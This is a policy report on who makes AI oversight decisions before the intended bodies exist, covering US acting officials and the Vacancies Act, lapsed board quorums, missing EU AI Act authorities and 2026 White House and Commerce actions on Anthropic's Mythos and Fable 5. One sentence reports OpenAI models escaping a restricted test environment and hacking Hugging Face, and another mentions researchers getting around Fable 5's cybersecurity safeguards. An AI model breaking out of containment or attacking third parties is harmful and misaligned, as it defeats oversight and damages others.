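# Legitimacy and error in AI oversight decisions made before the responsible bodies exist

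## What it means to decide before the oversight body exists

Officials and companies often have to make decisions about an AI system before the body responsible for those decisions can act. For example, a developer may want to release a finished frontier model (a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available). The law requires an AI safety board to judge the release, but the board has no members. Somebody with enough authority can still approve the release, refuse it, or leave the decision to the board.

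Until someone makes a decision, the legal default determines the outcome. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills before the US Congress that differ on this point. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so new ones would stay off the market until the regulator was staffed, unless transition rules provided otherwise. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies more on a power to block dangerous models, which would have no effect until someone held it.

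The board in this example is the intended body, meaning the board, authority, commission or office that a law, order, charter or plan designates to make a class of decisions. An interim decision is a decision within that body's remit that someone else makes before the body can act. The decision-maker may be a minister, a civil servant, a White House task force or the developer itself. Leaving the default in place also counts as an interim decision if whoever does so had the power to do otherwise.

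### Four ways for a body to be missing

"There is no board yet" can describe four different situations, and who may lawfully step in depends on which one applies.

In the simplest case, nobody has created the body. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three bills that would set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. Until it does, American oversight of frontier models runs largely through the White House and voluntary company pledges, such as the promise to hire outside auditors that Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and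 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Passing a law does not end the interval before an oversight body exists. A law may leave others to create the body, as with the national authorities that some EU member states were late to name under the bloc's AI Act. The delay can also be written into the law. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is developing. During those 18 months, the Secretary could stop a model, but probably without the full testing regime meant to inform that choice.

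A body can also exist in law with nobody appointed to it. In the clearest recent American case, which does not involve AI, President Trump removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) sets out the implications. The commission still exists, but nobody is left to vote. Even so, it is better placed than a new AI board with empty seats would be, because earlier commissioners made decisions that their successors can look up.

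An oversight body can also have members but too few for a quorum, the minimum number needed to take a valid decision. The quorum is three for the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog over surveillance programmes, as its former member Travis LeBlanc explained to Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers*. The board has had a single member since President Trump fired others. A lawsuit over two of the firings was still open in November 2026, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies.

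The board has continued to publish. In spring 2026 it released a report favourable to Section 702, the law under which US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden told people not to fall for it, saying it was the work of a lone member who had served in Trump's first administration. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports a board spokesperson's reply that such staff reports follow "sub-quorum rules", which the board adopted in October 2024, while it still had a quorum. Members of a working board can therefore set rules in advance for what happens in their absence.

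The board was more cautious about AI. PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that the board used no AI of the kind that federal rules cover, did not expect to start, lacked a quorum, and would "reevaluate its use of AI when the Board is quorate". Although the statement concerns only an agency's own office tools, it is a modest interim decision, because the board could not act as a board when it was made. It keeps current practice in place and commits the full board to reviewing it.

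The last case is a body that has staff, money and open files but no permanent head. Its work continues, but it is unclear who may sign its decisions. In AI, the post that matters most here is the head of the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. *Actings* (O'Connell, 2020) recounts a clearer example of the confusion this can cause, at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in November 2017. The bureau's director, Richard Cordray, named Leandra English as his deputy just before he left, and by statute the deputy serves as acting director. Within hours, the White House designated the budget director, Mick Mulvaney, instead. Both came to work claiming the job. English sued, a trial court sided with the President's choice, and she eventually dropped the case.

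### Acting officials, delegation and the 210-day rule

Most of the evidence on stand-in decision-makers comes from the United States and uses American government terms. Senate confirmation is the ordinary route into a senior federal post, in which the President nominates someone and the Senate votes. O'Connell (2025), a Stanford legal scholar who studies temporary leaders, puts the number of such posts at over 1,100. A vacancy is a post that legally exists but has no properly appointed holder. She measures a vacancy's length from the day the last proper appointee leaves to the day the next one starts.

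An acting official temporarily holds the powers of a vacant post without having been permanently appointed to it. Courts generally treat an acting officer as having the same authority as the officer he or she stands in for, according to the Congressional Research Service. A post or body can also delegate a power to a subordinate while remaining responsible for its use. An official who "performs the duties" of a vacant post under a delegation can have nearly all the authority of an acting official, usually with no time limit. O'Connell describes the result as a workaround on top of a workaround, since acting service avoids confirmation and delegation avoids the limits on acting service.

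Those limits come from the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, or Vacancies Act. When a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant, the "first assistant", normally the top deputy, automatically becomes the acting official. The President may instead choose someone the Senate has already confirmed to another post, in any agency. The President may also choose a senior employee of the same agency who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy and earns at least a GS-15 salary, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

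The usual limit is 210 days. The count starts on the day the vacancy occurs, so naming a new acting official does not restart it. For vacancies around the arrival of a new President the limit is effectively 300 days. An acting official may also serve while the Senate considers a first or second nominee, with another 210 days after each nomination that fails. All this adds up. O’Connell worked through a calendar in which the Senate returns two nominees in turn, and the acting service lasts more than two and a half years. (Actions that break these rules can have no legal force, though courts disagree about how far that goes.)

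The Act does not cover posts that a department head can fill without the Senate. It also does not cover members of the multi-member boards that govern independent agencies, according to *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Presidents therefore cannot use the Act to restore a board's quorum. President Trump has claimed an inherent power to appoint acting members anyway. The courts that had ruled on this claim by 2026 had rejected it, but appeals were still pending.

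The effects of losing a quorum vary. In O'Connell's examples, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against discipline, lost its quorum in January 2017 and stopped deciding cases. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in August 2019 and could no longer open audits, make rules or impose fines. The Postal Service's governors lacked a quorum for almost five years, during which a "Temporary Emergency Committee" ran critical operations under a delegation of doubtful legality. Congress sometimes reduces the problem by letting commissioners serve past the end of their terms until a successor arrives, but this only helps a body that has already had commissioners.

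### Why vacancies are the nearest evidence, and where the comparison fails

A vacancy resembles the opening example in that a power exists or is about to, its rightful holder is absent, and someone else uses it or leaves it unused. Vacancies are also common and have start and end dates, so researchers can count them and compare what agencies did with and without a confirmed head. Decisions made for AI bodies that do not yet exist are too few, recent and scattered for this kind of comparison. The most comprehensive dataset that O'Connell cites covers cabinet departments from 1977 to 2016, with more than 11,000 yearly observations of individual posts, nearly 20% of which had no Senate-confirmed holder. Acting officials are common even at the very top of government. From Ronald Reagan's inauguration to the end of Donald Trump's third year, cabinet departments had 171 confirmed secretaries and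 147 acting ones.

Unlike a vacant post, a body that was never created has no legal definition, past practice or record, so the analogy is incomplete.

The Vacancies Act applies when an officer dies, resigns or otherwise cannot do the job. The Justice Department's *Guidance on Application of Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998* (1999) explains vacancy in those terms, with firing, imprisonment and sickness as examples. All of these presuppose that somebody held the job, so the rest of the Act is hard to apply to a brand-new AI regulator. There is no departure from which to count 210 days, no deputy to step up, and no employee who worked at the agency for 90 days in the previous year. A confirmed official from elsewhere could in principle take over, but only once the office exists. If Congress wants someone to act in the meantime, it has to write that into the new law.

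An interim decider on frontier models also has no past practice to appeal to. Acting officials in the US government, by contrast, can draw on two centuries of untidy argument about what a stand-in may do. Congress first allowed temporary replacements at the State, Treasury and War departments in 1792, with no restriction on who they could be. It added a six-month limit in 1795, cut that to ten days in most cases in the 1860s, and raised it to 30 days in 1891, 120 in 1988 and 210 in 1998. The last change came after Congress found that acting officials filled about a fifth of Senate-confirmed posts in executive agencies, most of them past the legal time limit.

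An acting official inherits an office's record, which here means its earlier rulings, its procedures, and staff who remember why a rule is there. This was true even in the case closest to a never-filled post. In 2006 Congress began to require Senate confirmation for the head of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and no one was confirmed until July 2013. Acting directors ran the bureau almost without a break for more than seven years, but they had a record to inherit because the bureau was older than the confirmation requirement.

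Some of these differences favor acting officials, and others favor the person standing in for an AI regulator that does not yet exist. An acting official can rely on an experienced agency. If acting officials still do badly, someone deciding without an agency has little reason to expect to do better, and if acting officials do well, their staff may deserve the credit. But the stand-in for the AI regulator may be a confirmed cabinet secretary, who has more standing than most acting officials. Research on vacancies has also largely covered departments and agencies with a single head, so it applies better to a regulator inside the Commerce Department than to an independent AI commission.

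Another difference is that Congress has already designed the office a newly confirmed official takes over, while the design of a future AI body is still open, and people may copy it from whatever filled the gap. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) argued that early choices about AI institutions are hard to reverse and constrain later policy. She was writing about the design of new bodies, but her point plausibly extends to improvised arrangements that become the design.

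Who makes oversight decisions before the responsible body exists, and to whom do they answer? Do other people have reason to accept those decisions? How often are the decisions likely to be wrong, by letting through a dangerous system or stopping a safe one? Once the body exists, can it adopt or undo those earlier decisions?

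## Who decides when the intended body is missing

When a board or senior post is empty, its decisions can fall to the career staff below, a stand-in, a minister, an existing regulator or the companies themselves. Sometimes nobody decides, so cases pile up or rules go unenforced. Several of these can happen at once, as they have under the EU's AI Act.

### Career staff

Staff can lawfully decide only what someone with authority has delegated to them. In a US agency, a delegation normally stays in force after the head who signed it leaves, so the staff who hold it carry on with permits, inspections and routine enforcement.

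Congress considered this kind of preparatory work by staff when it wrote the Vacancies Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has traced the compromise through the Senate's drafting memos. Senator Fred Thompson's early drafts would have let only the agency head do the work of a vacant office that had no valid acting official. Democrats worried that one person could not do all of it. Under the compromise, staff could go on developing a policy, but the agency head would have to sign the final version.

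Leaders also choose when to give staff discretion. *Strategic Subdelegation* (2023), by Brian Feinstein and Jennifer Nou, examined recorded delegations from political appointees to civil servants and found that appointees delegated more when their views were closer to those of the civil servants, particularly toward the end of an administration. Staff therefore hold some of their discretion during a vacancy because an earlier leader agreed with them and chose to delegate to them, not just because the seat is empty.

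Boards are in a worse position than agencies with a single head. O'Connell warns that losing a quorum may paralyze them, since they typically can use neither acting officials nor delegation. PCLOB's sub-quorum rules avoided only part of this problem.

A new AI body has no past leader who could have delegated authority. Staff may already be working on its subject, but they can usually only advise. Austria has an AI Service Desk inside its broadcasting and telecoms regulator. A 2023 government plan indicated that the desk would eventually become an enforcement authority, but as of June 2026 Austria had not appointed one, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how EU countries are carrying out the AI Act. The desk supports companies and agencies preparing for the Act but cannot yet enforce it.

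### Acting officials and people "performing the duties"

The important question about acting officials is who picks them, and often the President does. By O'Connell's count, at least fifteen of the 147 acting cabinet secretaries since 1981 came from jobs that did not require Senate confirmation. President Trump once told reporters that he liked having acting officials because it "gives me more flexibility."

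The President used that flexibility in 2019, when he wanted Ken Cuccinelli to run the Department of Homeland Security. After Republican senators expressed concern about Cuccinelli's chances of confirmation, the President had him named principal deputy director of the immigration service. This new post was designed to count as "first assistant", so that Cuccinelli could become the service's acting director. O'Connell doubts that the Vacancies Act clearly allows someone to qualify this way after the vacancy has opened. Because the President chose Cuccinelli, it would be odd to describe this as discretion passing to staff.

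Acting officials are not always the President's allies, though. Sally Yates, an Obama appointee who stayed on as acting Attorney General in January 2017, refused to defend the new President's travel ban. He fired her and chose another Obama appointee to serve until the Senate confirmed Jeff Sessions. Yates had the full legal powers of the office but could use them only as long as the President tolerated it.

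Once the time limit on acting service runs out, the same work often continues under a different title. O'Connell identified at least 73 Senate-confirmed posts in April 2019 that had neither a confirmed nor an acting holder. She presumed that someone was doing each job under a delegation. A narrower search by the Constitutional Accountability Center in September 2020 found 21 posts where the time limit had passed and an agency website described someone as "performing the duties" or something similar. The two counts measure different things, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the practice was declining.

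The Cato Institute calls these people "pseudo-acting officials". Their position rests on a narrow definition in the Vacancies Act. An improper stand-in's action is void only if the law reserves that duty for the absent officer and nobody else. The executive branch has argued that it can delegate nearly every duty, which would leave the time limits with little force. (Whether courts agree is a separate question.)

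Officials who were neither confirmed nor formally acting have made important decisions. Vanita Gupta led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division in that position for nearly two years under President Obama and brought several enforcement actions. Under President Trump, officials with similar titles signed proposed and final regulations. Formally, they were all subordinates with delegated powers. But a subordinate can be a political appointee, so delegated power does not always go to a career civil servant.

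### Ministers and other political leaders

Authority can also pass to a superior. If a Senate-confirmed post has no valid acting official, the Vacancies Act lets the head of the agency perform even the duties reserved for that post. A cabinet secretary could therefore take over the work of a missing assistant secretary, but may be too busy to examine it closely.

This does not work for an independent board, because nobody has authority over it. It also does not quite describe a body that does not exist yet, because the legislature, the cabinet or a minister still holds the powers that body would have. A government that needs an AI authority quickly may name the minister as that authority.

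Two EU countries have given AI oversight roles to ministers. A Hungarian government decree made the Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale. Ireland made its Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment the national contact point and planned for a new National AI Office to take over by 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute counts both countries as having met their duty to name authorities.

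The Irish arrangement is more clearly interim, because the government said in advance who would take over and roughly when. It is not clear that Hungary's minister will hand over to another body. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, which is harder to guarantee when the authority is a politician whose ministry promotes business. In the United States, political leaders in the White House make oversight decisions about frontier models in the absence of the intended body.

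### Existing regulators and the companies themselves

Outside the United States and China, most oversight of general-purpose AI has gone to institutions that governments created for other purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer of their own, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 144 institutions with some role in governing this kind of AI, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators. The others included 53 ministries and departments, 33 sector regulators, 21 advisory bodies, 15 data protection authorities and two standards bodies.

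The label "dedicated regulator" is also too strong for five of the nine, which had no enforcement powers. These were the UK's AI Security Institute and similar institutes in Canada, Germany, India and Australia. The researchers also counted 31 institutions of any type that governments had set up specifically for AI, and only four had enforcement powers. One of those four, Kenya's Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, existed only in a bill.

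Existing regulators have a big advantage because companies already have to deal with them. A financial regulator can write to the banks it supervises about AI, and a bank that ignores the letter can expect the regulator to raise it at the next supervisory meeting. The financial guidance in the study created no statutory duties, but Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of its 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. An expert they interviewed gave an example from Chile, where the consumer agency recommended more transparency about AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

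However, these regulators have authority only over the companies they already supervise. Of 97 provisions in sector-specific rules, only four concerned testing the underlying AI model, and none of those was enforceable. A banking supervisor may be able to stop a bank from using a chatbot, but it has little power over the developer that trained the model. Existing regulators are therefore a reasonable substitute for a body meant to oversee how businesses use AI, but a poor one for a body meant to approve frontier models.

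Much of the remaining work falls to the companies. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, and some offered a choice between the two. A company that evaluates its own model before release makes much the same judgment a safety board would, but has a commercial interest in the result.

The figures come from a working paper and depend on how its researchers classified each institution and rule. The study is good evidence of which institutions oversee AI today, but it does not separate temporary arrangements from permanent ones. Some of these governments have no plans for an AI regulator and intend their existing agencies to keep the job, so no intended body is missing there.

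### When nobody decides

The US Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum from January 2017 until March 2022 and had no substitute to act in its place. Its administrative judges still held hearings and issued initial decisions on federal employees' appeals, but nobody could rule on either side's requests for the board to review those decisions. By the board's own count, nearly 3,800 cases were waiting when it regained a quorum.

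Staff kept deciding cases at the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the system worked more or less normally for anyone who accepted the judge's ruling. The damage was mostly in disputed cases, where a board is most needed. An employee who won before a judge could wait years to learn whether the win would stand.

A backlog leaves a record, with a file and a frustrated person for every stuck case, but an unenforced AI rule may leave none. People who never learn that an illegal system rejected their job application will not complain, and those who do learn may have no office to complain to. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by a missing AI authority.

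Some gaps are deliberate. The political scientist Christina Kinane has argued that presidents use vacancies as a policy tool, because leaving a post empty doesn't require Senate approval. She tested this on posts in the cabinet departments from 1977 to 2016. Broadly, presidents tended to leave posts empty where they wanted an agency to do less, and to use interim appointees where they wanted it to do more. An agency without leadership finds it hard to start anything new.

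Kinane's evidence is about patterns across many posts, so it cannot establish why any particular one was empty. Slow vetting, a hostile Senate or a shortage of willing candidates can also leave a post unfilled. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to treat every vacancy as an accident. The same incentive could apply to a new AI board. A president who disliked the law creating the board could sign it under political pressure and then nominate nobody, so the board would never reach a quorum.

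### The EU's missing AI authorities

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Act splits enforcement between two levels. National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots.

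Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name at least two authorities. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents and impose fines. A notifying authority approves the outside organizations that test certain high-risk systems before sale. A country without a notifying authority has nobody to approve new testers, which can also delay the private bodies that might otherwise have taken on some of the work.

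On 25 June 2025, a senior European Commission official wrote to all member states to remind them of the deadline (*National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Anticipating delays, the official asked any country that would not have its law ready to report what steps remained and when it expected to finish.

Many countries missed the deadline. Euronews (2025) reported that in September 2025 the Irish government, which had named about 15 existing bodies, described Ireland as one of the few fully ready countries. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, and marked three of those entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as still awaiting final adoption.

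The Future of Life Institute made a fuller count on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline:

| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly done: a draft law, an announcement or one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
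| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, were in the middle group. Germany's cabinet had adopted a bill in February, but parliament had not yet passed it. Poland was one of the few countries planning an entirely new body, a Commission on Development and Safety of AI. Its lower house had approved the law six days before the count.

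By contrast, all 27 countries had identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. Governments mainly had to list existing institutions, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Naming an enforcement authority often takes a new national law, which can be delayed in parliament.

Even the nine countries listed as complete may have gaps. Denmark is in the top row because a law in force since August 2025 named three authorities. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that when the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, the Danish government said it was still working out who would supervise them. A bill to set up the supervision had lapsed because of the March election. Perhaps the 2025 law covered only part of the Act, which would reconcile the two accounts.

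The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, Johan Busse, pointed out that a citizen who found an unlabeled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry also objected, saying that companies could not postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect an authority that could guide them.

A later survey, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), listed 72 regulatory bodies across 30 European countries on 1 September 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had spread enforcement over existing regulators, and only a couple, including Bulgaria, had no defined arrangement. But the survey gives Austria, Belgium and Estonia a central AI authority, although the June count had found none formally named in any of them. It appears to include bodies that governments intend to appoint, so it does not establish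 that the number of complete countries rose over the summer.

The AI Act's eight outright bans, on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, took effect in February 2025, six months before countries had to name authorities to enforce them. In a country without an authority, companies had to obey the bans, but nobody supervised them under the Act. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may cover some of the same conduct.

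The Commission could not take over from a missing national authority. It can begin infringement proceedings against a country that fails to name one, but that puts pressure on the government and does nothing about the AI systems in question. The Commission could interpret the rules, and it published guidelines on the banned practices, although national authorities enforce the bans. In November 2026 it was also consulting on a form that some users of high-risk systems will have to submit to their national authority. By the time the last authorities open, the Commission will have settled much of what the law means in practice.

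Meanwhile, since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its first step, on 1 September, was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents.

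The AI Office is enforcing the EU AI Act with very few people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarized a New York Times report that gave about 40 for the AI safety unit in the autumn. According to the same report, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it was unclear what the AI Office could do, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. So a body can exist, with legal powers and a budget, and still have trouble acting on a specific case.

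The EU narrowed the gap partly by delaying the rules. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The missing authorities were probably not the only reason, since worries about European competitiveness had slowed the Act in general.

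The delay spares companies from following complicated rules with nobody to explain them. It also leaves people whom these systems assess for jobs or loans without the Act's main protections for another 16 months. The postponement was itself a decision about AI oversight, and EU lawmakers made it before many of the national authorities were ready to work.

### What decides the route

These cases differ mainly in who holds the power if nobody takes any further step. In a department with a single head, that person usually holds it. When a board lacks a quorum, there may be no one who holds it, and when a release needs no approval, the developer does. The AI Office could not stand in for a missing German or Greek authority because the Act had given those powers to the member states.

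Whoever decides needs some knowledge of the system as well as the power to decide. A cabinet secretary who takes over a vacant office's decisions will mostly see the options that career officials put forward, so those officials can shape the result without signing anything.

Frontier AI developers hold much of the crucial information about their systems. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to share the results with a named authority. The UK's AI Security Institute has considerable expertise, but it tests the models that companies choose to submit. An interim decision-maker in government may therefore have the legal power to refuse a release but still depend on the applicant for most of the evidence.

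Who gains from the gap also matters, because those people often have some control over how long it lasts. Kinane's presidents had both the motive and the ability to leave a post empty. Existing regulators can benefit too. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate published recommendations on how to organize AI supervision, and draft legislation in April 2026 gave them the coordinating role. They may well be the best candidates, but a body that didn't exist yet had no chance to argue for itself.

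Companies differ on whether they want a regulator. A developer that wants to release a model quickly may be happy without one. The Danish companies wanted one because they already had to follow the rules and had nobody to ask what the rules meant. Denmark is also a reason not to read too much into motives, since its supervision bill lapsed because of the timing of an election.

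## The United States in 2026: decisions on frontier models without a body set up to make them

During 2026, White House offices and the Commerce Department decided who could use several of the most capable American AI models. Congress had not given any of these government bodies the job of approving AI releases. Orders, letters and company statements document some of the decisions, but the main evidence for others is what officials told reporters anonymously.

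### April: an objection to wider access to Mythos

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in early April. The company considered the model too dangerous to release widely because it could find and exploit software flaws, so it let a limited group of companies test Mythos on their own systems. Anthropic then planned to give access to roughly 70 companies and organizations. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that the White House objected, citing an administration official who spoke anonymously about private conversations.

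The reasons are less clear. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials worried more Mythos users might take up computing power and slow the government's own use of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson responded on the record that compute was "not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Security may also have mattered, since a few unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. If computing power was the main worry, the White House was acting partly as a customer protecting its supply, which is different from judging whether a model is safe.

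Officials cited no legal power in public. There was no order to appeal against, and Anthropic could in principle have gone ahead. But it was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, and a company in that position might well treat an objection as an instruction. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

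### May: a signing cancelled three hours beforehand

The government's closest equivalent to a specialist AI regulator was a small testing unit in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 5 May the administration announced voluntary agreements by several leading developers to give the unit access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

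The White House also drafted an executive order to make such reviews more formal. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), on 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, then called it off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. President Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

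Anonymous officials gave a fuller explanation, saying that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had phoned the President that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the AI industry that voluntary reviews could become a de facto licensing regime, which would slow American developers and help China catch up. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump-aligned figures had asked for mandatory testing.

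Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, agreed that a voluntary program could later become the template for a mandatory one, even though the leaked draft explicitly ruled out licensing. They also thought that a 90-day window would delay releases and that officials who helped choose early users could favor some companies. They considered an order worth these drawbacks because, without one, they expected officials to keep obtaining access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and to overreach in the first real emergency. The government took its most drastic step 17 days after they published.

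### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It says action is needed because advanced AI raises "new national security considerations", and promises to avoid burdensome regulation.

The order gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to design a review process. The last two were to work through the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The secretaries had to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The secretaries also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before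 other trusted partners received it, and choose those partners together with officials.

Commerce had only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent. The order does not mention CAISSI.

Under the order's terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could therefore decline to take part, but a developer that did take part could not use the order to challenge the result.

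### The instruction to stop publishing

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). One of those officials was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who heads a White House office, not the Commerce Department. CAISSI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials reportedly felt that the order had assigned some of CAISSI's existing work to a new group.

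A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction. The evidence that the reports stopped is better. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says that the unit no longer publishes its research and that in August Congress began asking why.

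The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a reasonable argument for keeping some test results secret, but a weaker one for publishing nothing, because the public then cannot tell whether CAISSI tested a model or what it broadly concluded. That lack of information soon mattered in the dispute over Fable 5.

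### 12 June: export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained the letter and also found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

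Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit against the government, so its commentary isn't neutral.)

Lutnick relied on export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

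The department uses "is informed" letters for this second purpose. Such a letter binds one company immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally need. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but a letter doesn't need their formal approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

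Lawyers disagreed about how well the law fitted. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and had said in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* added that the military intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

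### What each side said about the risk

The government's concern began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

Sacks made the government's case most fully in public. By Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed senior official similarly blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

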